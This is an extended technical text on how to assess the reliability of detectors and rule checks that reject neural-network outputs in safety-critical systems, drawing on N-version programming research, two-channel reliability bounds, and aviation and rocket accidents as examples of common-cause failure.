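Tests on real demands can support a safety claim without a theory of novelty, but they need many demands. Suppose that a rejection layer fails on a share *p* of demands. If the demands are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, developers need enough demands to make a clean result unlikely for any worse layer:

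0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The layer must therefore pass 2,995 demands without a failure. If it fails once, the requirement rises to about 4,740 demands with no second failure. For other targets, the number of failure-free demands required is roughly 3 divided by the permitted failure rate. A pfd below 0.1 requires 29 demands, one below 0.01 requires 299, and one below 0.0001 requires 29,956.

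The rejection layer is needed only when the main model makes a dangerous error, so testing the layer takes more data when the model is better. In the earlier braking example, the model overlooks 1 pedestrian in 100, and the layer may miss at most 1% of those errors. To show this, the layer must catch 299 model errors without a miss, and collecting that many errors takes about 29,900 encounters with pedestrians. Testing the complete system against its target of 1 failure in 10,000 takes 29,956 encounters, so assessing the layer separately saves almost no representative testing. Developers could collect errors faster by staging difficult scenes, but the result would then depend on the scenes they chose.

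Testing cannot practically demonstrate much lower failure rates. By the same reasoning, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a thousand vehicles running day and night. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning, which combines test results with prior belief. If all failure rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after *t* hours without a failure the chance of surviving another *s* hours is *t* / (*t* + *s*). This is one half when *s* equals *t*, so an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000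 years for one machine. Strong prior evidence could reduce the testing required, but they found none strong enough to make it feasible.

All these calculations also assume that developers draw the test demands at random from the conditions of use. Suppose 1 demand in 200 is of a kind nobody foresaw, and the detector misses every one. The pfd is then at least 0.005, five times the limit in the first example. A random sample of 2,995 demands would contain about 15 of these cases and would almost certainly expose the problem. A test set built from foreseen conditions would contain none, so the layer could pass three million such tests and still have this pfd.

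Random sampling from real use thus covers unforeseen inputs, but such a sample is hard to get before the system is in use. The driver-assistance period that Cheng and colleagues propose could supply one. They suggest treating all the data that a fleet collects over an extended period, such as a year, as the population for statistical tests. Someone would have to find the model's errors in the recordings without relying on the model or the detector; otherwise the errors that the detector missed would go uncounted. The result would describe only that year's driving conditions, and later inputs may differ. Hodge and colleagues list possible reasons, including blurred images from faulty cameras and heavier rain or fog than the designers anticipated.

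## When can the failure probabilities of two channels be multiplied?

The failure probabilities of two channels can be multiplied only if the channels fail independently, meaning that one channel's failure on a demand does not change the other's chance of failing on it. If a neural network and a separate safety channel each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and do so independently, both fail together on 1 demand in a million. Supporting this figure at 95% confidence would then take about 3,000 failure-free test demands for each channel, instead of the 3 million needed to test the pair directly.

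### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter chooses the majority output. The scheme relies on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, 1986). Programmers at two universities wrote the versions independently from the same specification (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, 1990).

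Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases and checked the answers against another version that they presumed correct. Most versions were extremely reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if they failed independently. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes their conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

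Having several versions still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, reports that the average three-version voting system from the experiment was about ten times as reliable as the average single version. But some voting systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to any one system. In another experiment, which used professional programmers, a two-version system prevented about 70% of the failures that its main version would have had alone. This is a useful gain, but far smaller than multiplying the failure probabilities of two reliable versions would predict.

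According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun generating many programs from the same specification again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained the result without supposing that the teams communicated or copied each other. They imagined all the programs that a development process might produce, and defined the difficulty *θ*(*x*) of a demand *x* as the probability that a randomly chosen one of those programs fails on it. Two programs chosen independently both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all demands, the probability that both fail is

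E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

Here E[*θ*] is the average program's pfd, so (E[*θ*])² is the product that independence would give. The variance is zero if every demand is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so independent development does not produce independent failures. If one program fails on a demand, that demand was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

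Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with five possible demands. The easiest one accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. On the other four, a random program fails with a probability between 10% and 70%. The average pfd is 0.58%, so multiplying the pfds of two channels gives a joint failure probability of 0.0034%. The correct figure is 0.37%, 110 times as high.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to channels built by different methods, which may find different demands hard. If *θA* and *θB* are the two difficulty functions, then

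joint pfd = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(*θA*, *θB*).

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for A tend also to be hard for B. Suppose that a tenth of demands are hard for both channels, that each channel fails on 1% of these, and that neither fails on the rest. Each pfd is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. Even if the failures are independent among the hard demands, the joint pfd is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the product. Concentrating the same number of failures on fewer demands makes the discrepancy larger:

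| Share of demands that are hard | Each channel's failure rate on them | Each channel's pfd | Joint pfd | Joint pfd divided by the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the second channel adds nothing. Testing each channel separately would not distinguish between the rows, because the individual pfds are the same in every row.

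The covariance can also be negative. If one tenth of demands were hard only for A and a different tenth only for B, the channels would never fail together, and multiplying their failure probabilities would overstate the risk. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They also warn that using different sensors does not justify assuming that two channels fail independently. Different sensors reduce the chance of simultaneous physical failures, but the software that interprets their readings may still tend to fail on the same demands.

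The formula also applies to one finished pair of channels, such as a trained network and its detector. Each channel either fails or succeeds on a given demand, so the demand's difficulty for that channel is 1 or 0. The covariance depends on how much the two channels' failures overlap.

### A detector has the same problem

Engineers are often more willing to trust a checker than a second version of the same program. A checker only has to judge an answer, so it can be simpler than a program that produces one, and it seems likely to make different mistakes. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) studied whether this difference makes a system with a checker easier to assess. They modelled a primary program, corresponding to the main model here, and a checker that reads the demand and the primary's output.

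A checker's coverage is defined only for a particular primary, because two primaries given the same demands may make different errors and so present the checker with different cases. A change in those cases can change coverage substantially. In the runway experiment, box abstraction caught about 20% of the network's errors on ordinary images but only 6% in heavy noise, although neither the network nor the detector had changed.

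Let *C*(*x*) be the coverage on demand *x*, meaning the share of the primary's possible failures on that demand that the checker catches. The probability of an undetected failure is then

P(undetected failure) = pfdA × (1 − E[*C*]) − Cov(*θA*, *C*).

If coverage is lowest on the demands where the primary fails most, the covariance is negative, so subtracting it raises the probability of an undetected failure.

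Suppose that 90% of images are clear and 10% are foggy. The main model is wrong on 0.1% of clear images and 10% of foggy ones, and the detector catches 99% of its errors on clear images and 50% in fog. Weighted by image frequency, the detector's average coverage is 94.1%. The model is wrong on 1.09% of all images, and multiplying this by the average miss rate of 5.9% gives about 6 undetected errors per 10,000 images. But most of the errors occur in fog, so the detector catches only 54% of them, and about 50 per 10,000 images go undetected.

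The earlier braking calculation avoided this mistake by using a miss rate *m* measured on the model's own errors. But *m* can change if the model or the mix of conditions changes. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 10,000 demands and the detector misses 10 of them. After retraining, the model makes only 60 errors in 10,000 demands, but the detector misses 15 of them, so the system fails 50% more often.

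Popov and Strigini raise a similar objection to estimating coverage by fault injection, in which engineers insert artificial faults and count how many the checker catches. They think it can work for memory errors caused by cosmic rays, since a stronger beam of the same radiation should produce the same kinds of error more often. It is much less convincing for design faults, because the artificial faults may not resemble the real ones, so in principle the coverage in service could be anything from 0 to 100%. Testing a detector with artificial fog and noise has the same weakness.

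### A channel that may never fail

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which the probabilities can safely be multiplied. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Two systems there can shut down the reactor. The primary protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim plausibly that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and does not depend on software. The primary system was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000, but the regulator accepted 1 in 1,000 after a later study found that the risk would still be tolerable.

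Because the secondary channel is simple, an assessor could estimate the probability that it can fail at all, rather than how often it fails. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never violate the critical safety properties, however long it operates. A perfect channel need not meet every detail of its specification. They set aside failures caused by worn-out parts, which engineers can treat separately.

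Let *pA* be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and *pB* the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, since either a success by A or a perfect B would prevent the failure.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, not something that varies between demands. If *pA* and *pB* are known, A's failure on a particular demand therefore does not change the probability that B is imperfect.

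It follows that

P(system fails) ≤ *pA* × *pB*.

If *pA* is 1 in 1,000 and *pB* is 1 in 100, the system's pfd is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound holds even if some demands are hard, because the second step already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. B's pfd could not replace *pB* here, because B's pfd depends on which demands are hard.

Littlewood and Rushby interpret *pB* as the share of imperfect channels among all those the same development process might produce for the same problem, since any one finished channel either has a fault or does not. Evidence for a low value includes a simple design, a formal specification that captures the safety properties, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for highly assured software. A single failure in the final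 tests invalidates the claim, and the developers must then replace the whole channel.

### What the assessor believes

No assessor knows *pA* or *pB* exactly, so Littlewood and Rushby separate aleatory uncertainty, which is chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the assessor's ignorance about it. The bound removes dependence in the world, but the assessor's beliefs about the two numbers can still be dependent. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements and become less confident in B too.

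Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, *pA* is 1 in 10,000 and *pB* is 1 in 1,000. Otherwise *pA* is 1 in 100 and *pB* is 1 in 10. Multiplying the average values gives about 1.2 in 100,000. Averaging the product over the two possibilities gives about 10 in 100,000, more than eight times as much.

A full treatment would need the assessor's joint probability distribution for *pA* and *pB*, which people find very hard to state. Littlewood and Rushby simplify the task by gathering every shared doubt into one probability, *C*. It covers faults common to both channels, including mistaken safety requirements, and they assume that the system always fails if such a fault exists. If *PA* and *PB* are the assessor's average estimates of *pA* and *pB* when there is no common fault, then

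P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *PA* × *PB*.

With *C* at 1 in 100,000, *PA* at 1 in 1,000 and *PB* at 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. Reducing both *PA* and *PB* to 1 in 10,000 lowers their product to 1 in 100 million, but the bound falls only to about 1 in 100,000 because *C* is unchanged. Littlewood and Rushby chose this value for *C* partly because British nuclear guidance recommends a limit of 1 in 100,000 on claims about common-cause failure. They acknowledge that their method may therefore be inadequate for systems that must be far more reliable.

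Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a way to avoid *C* by "multiplying the claims and adding the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that *pA* is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that *pB* is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 1 in 100 million. But the result doesn't limit how badly the system might perform in the remaining 15% of cases.

### Unwanted activations

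Either channel of a two-channel protection system can, on its own, shut down a system that was working properly, so the channels' rates of unwanted shutdown add. Littlewood and Rushby give the simple channel a separate probability of imperfection for this kind of failure, because a channel that never misses a demand may still trigger a shutdown when there is no demand.

They apply the same reasoning to a monitor, which watches the main channel and raises an alarm but does not do its job. This is the arrangement closest to a rejection layer. If the main channel fails at a rate *FA*, then

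rate of undetected failures ≤ *M*₁ + *FA* × *PB*₁,

rate of unwanted alarms ≤ *M*₂ + *FB* × *PB*₂.

*PB*₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to misses, and *PB*₂ is the probability that it is imperfect with respect to unwanted alarms. *FB* is the rate of unwanted alarms if the monitor is imperfect in the second respect. *M*₁ and *M*₂ allow for failures in anything the channels share, such as a sensor. Littlewood and Rushby think that a *PB*₁ of 1 in 1,000 would already greatly reduce the risk from missed failures. If an unwanted alarm can cause serious harm, *PB*₂ may have to be as low as 1 in a million, although tests that limit *FB* can relax this requirement.

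A false alarm from a monitor can cause harm. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled several times and rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. A monitor treated any roll rate above that threshold as implausible, and so as evidence of a faulty data connection. It triggered a reset that left the pilots' instrument displays blank for a time while they were struggling to recover the aircraft.

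The monitor had worked as specified, so a proof of its software would not have prevented the incident. The mistake was treating a high roll rate as a reliable sign of a fault. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong concept for the link between a monitored property and the event it should indicate. That link holds better on some demands than on others, so assessors have to express it as a reliability.

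### Nearly perfect channels

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement of perfection. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its pfd is no higher than some very small number *ε*. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of never failing if its pfd is 1 in 10,000.

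Let *pB* now be the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. If B is quasi-perfect, the joint pfd cannot exceed *ε*, because the channels fail together only when B fails. Otherwise the earlier argument applies. The combined bound is

P(system fails) ≤ *ε*(1 − *pB*) + *pA* × *pB*.

Claiming quasi-perfection instead of perfection makes it easier to learn from tests. No number of successful tests can distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails once in ten billion demands, so confidence in perfection stops growing, while confidence in quasi-perfection can continue to grow. In one example by Zhao and colleagues, *ε* is 1 in a million and the assessor wants at least 85% confidence. Increasing the number of failure-free tests from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the bound on the system's pfd from 74 in a million to 1 in a million. If the claim is perfection, the bound stays at 76 in a million.

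The results also depend heavily on what the assessor can rule out. In another example, *ε* is 1 in 10 million, and the assessor is 95% confident that *pA* is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that *pB* is below 1 in 100. The bound on the average pfd is still about 5%, because both beliefs may be wrong at once and the system may then always fail. If the assessor is also certain that *pA* is no higher than 1 in 1,000 and *pB* no higher than 1 in 10, the bound falls to about 5 in a million. Zhao and colleagues accept that some assessors will not be able to state even these limited beliefs, and say the honest course is then to make no claim.

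### Possible perfection in a learned detector

If a detector gives some dangerous model errors the same scores as some correct answers, any threshold either lets those errors through or rejects those correct answers, so the detector cannot be perfect in both respects. If it has missed even one dangerous error in testing, *pB* is 1 and the bound *pA* × *pB* equals *pA*. The detector then does not lower the bound, even if it catches most errors. The three runway detectors together missed 232 of about 447 errors, so they cannot be claimed to catch every error.

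The best reply is that the detector only needs to be perfect at catching dangerous errors. Developers could make the threshold strict enough to reject every dangerous error and accept many false rejections. Littlewood and Rushby's argument allows this because it treats misses and unwanted alarms separately. But that threshold is hard to find. If developers set it just low enough to reject all *n* known errors, the next error of the same kind still has up to a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of scoring below it and being missed. With 447 known errors, that is 1 in 448. This miss rate is useful, but it isn't a reason to believe that the detector catches every dangerous error, and the threshold might also reject most good approaches.

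A more ambitious defence would prove that the scores do not overlap. The definition of perfection does not exclude channels that learned from data. For example, the distance rule studied by Garov and Chaudhuri never misses a novel input if a wide enough gap separates novel inputs from familiar ones. An assessor's doubt about that gap would be the same for every demand, so it could serve as *pB*. But the assumption of such a gap is hard to justify for a vehicle, and the gap would not help with errors on familiar images.

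Quasi-perfection is of limited help. A detector that monitors the model's errors fails only when the model makes a dangerous error and the detector accepts it. The detector's probability of failure on demand (pfd), taken over all demands, is therefore the undetected failure rate of the two together, which is what the assessor set out to establish.

What remains is a measured miss rate and a separate claim about the software. Let *m* be the share of the model's dangerous errors that the detector would accept if its program worked exactly as designed, and let *pB* be the probability that the program has a fault. An error gets through only if the design accepts it or the program is faulty, so

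P(undetected error) ≤ *pA* × (*m* + *pB*).

Like the braking calculation, this bound does not assume independence. When detection is weak, a proof of the program can do little to lower the bound. For the runway detectors, *m* was about 0.52, so reducing *pB* from 0.01 to 0.001 would lower the bound by less than 2%.

### Possible perfection in a rule check

The landing-cone check compares six readings with fixed limits. Developers could specify those comparisons formally and prove that the program carries them out, or use existing tools to generate a monitor from the specification. A *pB* of 1 in 1,000 for the software seems plausible. If the aircraft is outside the cone on 1 approach in 100, the chance that an approach is outside the cone and the check fails to reject it is then at most 1 in 100,000, plus an allowance for wrong readings. The two probabilities can be multiplied because an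 unusual approach does not make a programming fault more likely.

This claim covers only whether the aircraft has left the cone, so it doesn't cover misplaced boxes. In the runway test, the network was wrong and the aircraft was outside the cone in 4.6% of images. In another 15.6%, the network was wrong while the aircraft was inside the cone, and even a perfect check would have missed all of those errors. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the check was faulty would add at most 0.0046 percentage points to that 15.6%. Further work on the check's program would therefore help very little, while a rule that covered more of the network's errors could help a great deal.

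The limits also need justification. The ten-degree limit on roll marks the edge of a normal approach, not the point where the network becomes dangerous. On Flight 903, a plausible limit was wrong in a rare situation that its designers had apparently not considered.

Rules are much easier to justify when they test for the hazard itself, as the mobile robot's braking-distance check does. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking monitored properties from the safety case for this reason. Their example is an Airbus A340 on which two engines stopped in 2005 because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Another computer ignored a separate low-fuel warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed. They argue that monitoring how fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

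For the runway system, the equivalent might be a rule that compares the image-based position with a satellite receiver's and rejects the image if they differ too much. It could catch the taxiway error, because a parallel taxiway at a large airport is usually more than 100 metres from the runway. The program implementing this rule would be simple enough for a claim of possible perfection. The receiver's accuracy and availability would still need measured failure rates, and the rule could not detect position errors smaller than the receiver's own.

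## Which common causes can make the model and the detector fail together?

Littlewood and Rushby combined every fault that two channels might share into one probability, *C*, and in their example it soon outweighed everything else. To reduce *C* for a neural network and its detector, developers have to find the individual causes. A shared cause is dangerous when it makes the main model err and the detector accept the error on the same demand. If it makes the detector reject instead, it only reduces availability, provided the fallback is safe.

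### A mistaken specification

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement. One was active, the other was a running backup, and their hardware and software were identical. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software taken over from Ariane 4:

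1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so a variable that depended on this speed grew larger than the developers had expected.
2. The software tried to convert the variable from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, and the conversion failed.
3. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit did the same in the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds later.
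4. The flight computer treated the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course, and the aerodynamic loads tore it apart.

The failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and nobody tested the units on that trajectory. A second team writing its own program from the same specification could easily have made the same mistake.

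On Ariane 501, the error check worked, but switching to the backup failed because the backup had the same fault. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blames a culture that considered only random hardware failures, for which a second identical unit is a sensible remedy.

The runway network and its landing-cone check depend on the same operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD omits parallel taxiways, the training set may contain few of them and the check will have no rule for them. Developers can reduce this risk by having different people derive the detector's requirements from the hazards, not from the network's specification, and by comparing the requirements and the specification with recordings from real use.

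Separation of this kind is hard to maintain. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, report that in an earlier Boeing project that led to the 777's flight controls, the separate software teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Even if the teams stay separate, a hazard that everyone overlooked remains.

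### The same sensor and preprocessing

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Learmonth, Western Australia, when it suddenly pitched down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) attributes the accident to one faulty data unit and a flaw in the software that filtered its readings.

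The aircraft had three such units. Each supplied the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. The flight computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either reading differed too much from the median of all three, the computers kept the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next average without comparing the readings again. A single spike therefore did no harm, but a second spike entered the average if it was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended. In the ATSB reconstruction, unit 1 gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave 2.3, so the computers used about 26 degrees and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. Units 2 and 3 were working normally throughout.

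Each computer also had a command channel and a monitor channel, and different teams had written their software from the same specification. Both channels used the same filtering method, so the monitor could not recognise the spike as false. The channels sampled the data at slightly different times, so their calculations briefly differed and the monitor reported a fault, but only after the elevators had moved. Littlewood and Rushby cite the accident as a reminder that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus redesigned the filter so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it.

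For a neural network, a simple equivalent is a frozen camera that keeps sending its last picture of a clear road. The picture is familiar, the network describes it correctly, and any detector that judges single images accepts it, but the car may hit a pedestrian who has since stepped into the road. Preprocessing can also make both fail. If software shrinks each image until a distant pedestrian covers less than a pixel, neither the network nor a detector that receives the shrunken image has any information about the pedestrian.

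Developers can guard against frozen images with a time stamp or counter on each frame. The detector can also take the original image before preprocessing, or use a sensor that measures a different quantity. Nuclear protection systems, for example, use separate channels to measure temperature, pressure and flow.

Different sensors still observe the same surroundings, so heavy rain can impair both a camera and a laser. Ashmore and colleagues point out that two working sensors of the same kind will rarely give very different data. The software that compares or combines the sensors' data is also a new shared component, as it was at Learmonth.

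### The same training data and labels

Suppose that annotators label 200 images of taxiways as runways, and the main model learns to mark taxiways as runways. Box abstraction is supposed to discard images that the network misclassifies, but the network's answers on these images match the labels, so the developers keep them. The taxiway features then enlarge the boxes of accepted values. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the evaluation counts each taxiway marked as a runway as a correct answer, so the measured miss rate doesn't include these errors.

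Contaminated test data can also distort the score of a sound detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a widely used benchmark in which a class the network had been trained on appeared among the supposedly novel images. Correcting the test procedure raised the AUROC from 0.326, well below chance, to 0.911.

A novelty detector has to reflect what the main model was trained on, so the usual advice to train the detector on different data can backfire. If the detector's training images include snow and the model's do not, the detector will accept snowy scenes that the model was never trained on, whereas a detector also trained without snow can reject them as novel. Developers should therefore train the detector on the model's training images. They should also collect separate data to test both parts and have a second team check the labels independently.

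Using separate labelling teams and data sets does not prevent every shared mistake. Two teams may misread the same ambiguous image, especially if they follow the same labelling guide. Neither data set is likely to contain scenes that are too dangerous to record.

### Shared internal features

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, describe feature collapse, in which a network maps novel inputs onto features that belong to familiar ones. Suppose that a network reduces three input values to two features,

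*φ*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₃).

The familiar input (1, 1, 0) and the novel input (5, −3, 0) have the same features, *φ* = (2, 0). Any detector that uses only *φ* must give them the same score, whether it relies on Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours or boxes. More training data or a stricter threshold cannot separate them. Detectors that use the network's output have the same problem, because the network computes its output from those features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) therefore calls such errors irreducible.

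Collapse is a side effect of useful learning, because training rewards a network for ignoring whatever does not help it tell the known classes apart. If the runway network ignores snow in the surrounding fields and finds the runway, the collapse is harmless. It becomes dangerous when the network ignores the detail that distinguishes a taxiway from a runway, because the network then gives the wrong answer and the detector does not flag the image.

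One countermeasure is to train the network so that different inputs keep different features. Mukhoti and colleagues express this as a bi-Lipschitz constraint:

*K*ₗ × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x*′)) ≤ *K*ᵤ × *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *d* is the distance between two inputs or between their features, and *K*ₗ and *K*ᵤ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out collapse. In the example, the inputs are about 5.7 units apart but their features are 0 apart, which violates the lower bound for every positive *K*ₗ. The upper bound prevents tiny changes to an input from causing large changes in its features.

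In practice, developers encourage this property but do not guarantee it. They can use residual layers, which add a correction *g*(*x*) to their input, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much *g* can stretch distances. If *g* stretches them by at most a factor *c* below 1, the layer preserves at least 1 − *c* of the distance between any two inputs. If *c* is 0.5, 20 such layers are guaranteed to preserve only 0.5²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original distance. This guarantee does not hold for networks that shrink the image as they process it.

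Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. The clothing features overlapped with the digit features in two older designs without spectral normalisation, but were clearly separate in a residual network with it. The networks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation. In another test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with this method reached an AUROC of 0.98 on house numbers but 0.91 on the objects in CIFAR-100, which resemble its training images more closely.

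Distance between images is also a crude measure of danger. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel may change thousands of values, while adding a distant pedestrian changes only a few. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) therefore requires distances between features to correspond to meaningful distances between inputs, which are much harder to specify. Other methods train the network to retain more information about its input. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) contrasts this approach with preserving distances.

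The more thorough remedy is a detector with its own features, such as an autoencoder that takes the raw image as input. This removes the direct link but loses the information that probably helped box abstraction outperform the other two runway detectors. A separate detector may also learn to ignore the same details as the model if its training rewards the same shortcuts.

### Thresholds tuned on the model's selection data

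Developers often train several networks, keep the one with the fewest errors on a validation set, and then use the same set to choose the detector's threshold. The chosen network probably did well on that set partly by chance, so the set contains too few of the errors that the detector will need to catch in operation.

Suppose 20 candidate networks would each be wrong on 10% of inputs in use. If they err independently, the best of them will make about 82 errors on average on 1,000 validation images, instead of 100. The developers can tolerate at most 20 undetected errors per 1,000 images, so they choose a threshold at which the detector misses 20 of the 82. This 24% miss rate gives about 24 undetected errors per 1,000 images in use, a fifth more than they intended. The true figure will probably be higher, because they also fitted the threshold to those particular 82 errors. Real candidates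 share many of their errors, so selecting the best network has a smaller effect than in this example.

The remedy is to use separate data for training the network, choosing among candidates, setting the threshold and running the final test. The data should be split by airport, season or route rather than by individual frame, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. However, if all four sets come from one summer of recording, none will include winter conditions. A final test set also loses its value if developers revise the system after each failure and run the same test again.

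### Shared computers, compilers and number formats

When the detector runs on the same processor as the main model, as in the emergency braking experiment, a delay in one can leave the other without enough computing time. One program can also overwrite the other's memory. Ashmore and colleagues recommend partitioning, which gives each program protected memory and processing time, and a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm if a program fails to report on schedule.

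They also warn about special values such as NaN ("not a number"), which can result from dividing zero by zero. A NaN in the preprocessed image can spread through the network and into the detector's score. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, comparisons such as > and ≤ are always false when either value is NaN. A program that rejects an input if *S* > *τ* will therefore accept it when *S* is NaN. If the rule is instead "accept only if *S* ≤ *τ*", the program will reject it. The two rules give the same result for every ordinary number, so tests with ordinary images would not reveal the difference.

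Aircraft makers go further and use different hardware. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer, built around different processors. In one early incident, an aircraft's air conditioning failed, and both computers of one type failed because their batch contained a part that did not tolerate the heat. The other type took over. On the Boeing 777, each flight computer contains three kinds of processor, which also require different compilers.

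Different processors may still share a power supply, cooling or a mathematical library. A long service record does not rule out a hidden common fault. In 2020, the three primary flight control computers of a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, although the software had no similar event on record in more than 8.7 million flight cycles. The pilots braked manually and stopped the aircraft about 30 feet from the end of the runway.

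### An adversary who knows both parts

A probability of failure on demand applies to demands that arise by chance, but an attacker chooses the demand. An attacker who knows both the model and the detector would naturally choose an input that defeats both. A detector that misses only 1 in 1,000 ordinary errors could miss every error caused by such inputs.

Even attacks on the main model alone can be hard to detect. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several detectors' scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image. Photographs altered slightly to cause errors got scores closer to those of familiar photographs than pictures of butterflies or handwritten digits did. An attacker who also tried to fool the detector would probably do better.

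Ferreira and colleagues conclude that such attacks need separate monitors because they are likely to fool general ones. Developers can also restrict access to the system's inputs and internal details, train the network on attacked images, and check its answer against another kind of sensor. Keeping the detector secret helps only until someone works out how it behaves. An attacker can also alter the scene without access to the computer, for example by painting false lane markings on a road.

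### How engineers search for shared causes

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a dependent-failure analysis wherever the safety argument relies on two elements being independent. The analysis covers common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which a fault in one element makes another fail. Engineers check each pair of elements for possible connections, such as shared resources, shared input data, identical components, a common environment or the same development tools. If a connection could plausibly make both elements fail, they either change the design and check that the change works, or justify leaving it as it is. The standard was not written for learned functions, so engineers have to add training data, labels and learned features to the list themselves.

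Aviation's equivalent is in ARP4761A, the 2023 revision of an industry guideline on safety assessment. It looks for common causes in three ways:

- **Zonal safety analysis** examines each part of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours.
- **Particular risks analysis** follows outside events such as fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre through every system that they could affect.
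- **Common mode analysis** checks whether failures that a fault tree treats as independent really are.

Common mode analysis applies most directly to the rejection layer. A fault tree for the runway system would combine "the network misplaces the box" with "the detector accepts it". The analyst then has to ask what could cause both, including errors in requirements, design, manufacture and maintenance. Ashmore and colleagues note that the original 1996 guideline gave techniques for finding such weaknesses in software but did not describe how to protect against them. They found no agreed way to measure how much protection a design provides.

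These methods depend on someone thinking of the cause. Airbus put the A330's flight controls through peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations, but none revealed the flaw in the filter.

### The beta factor

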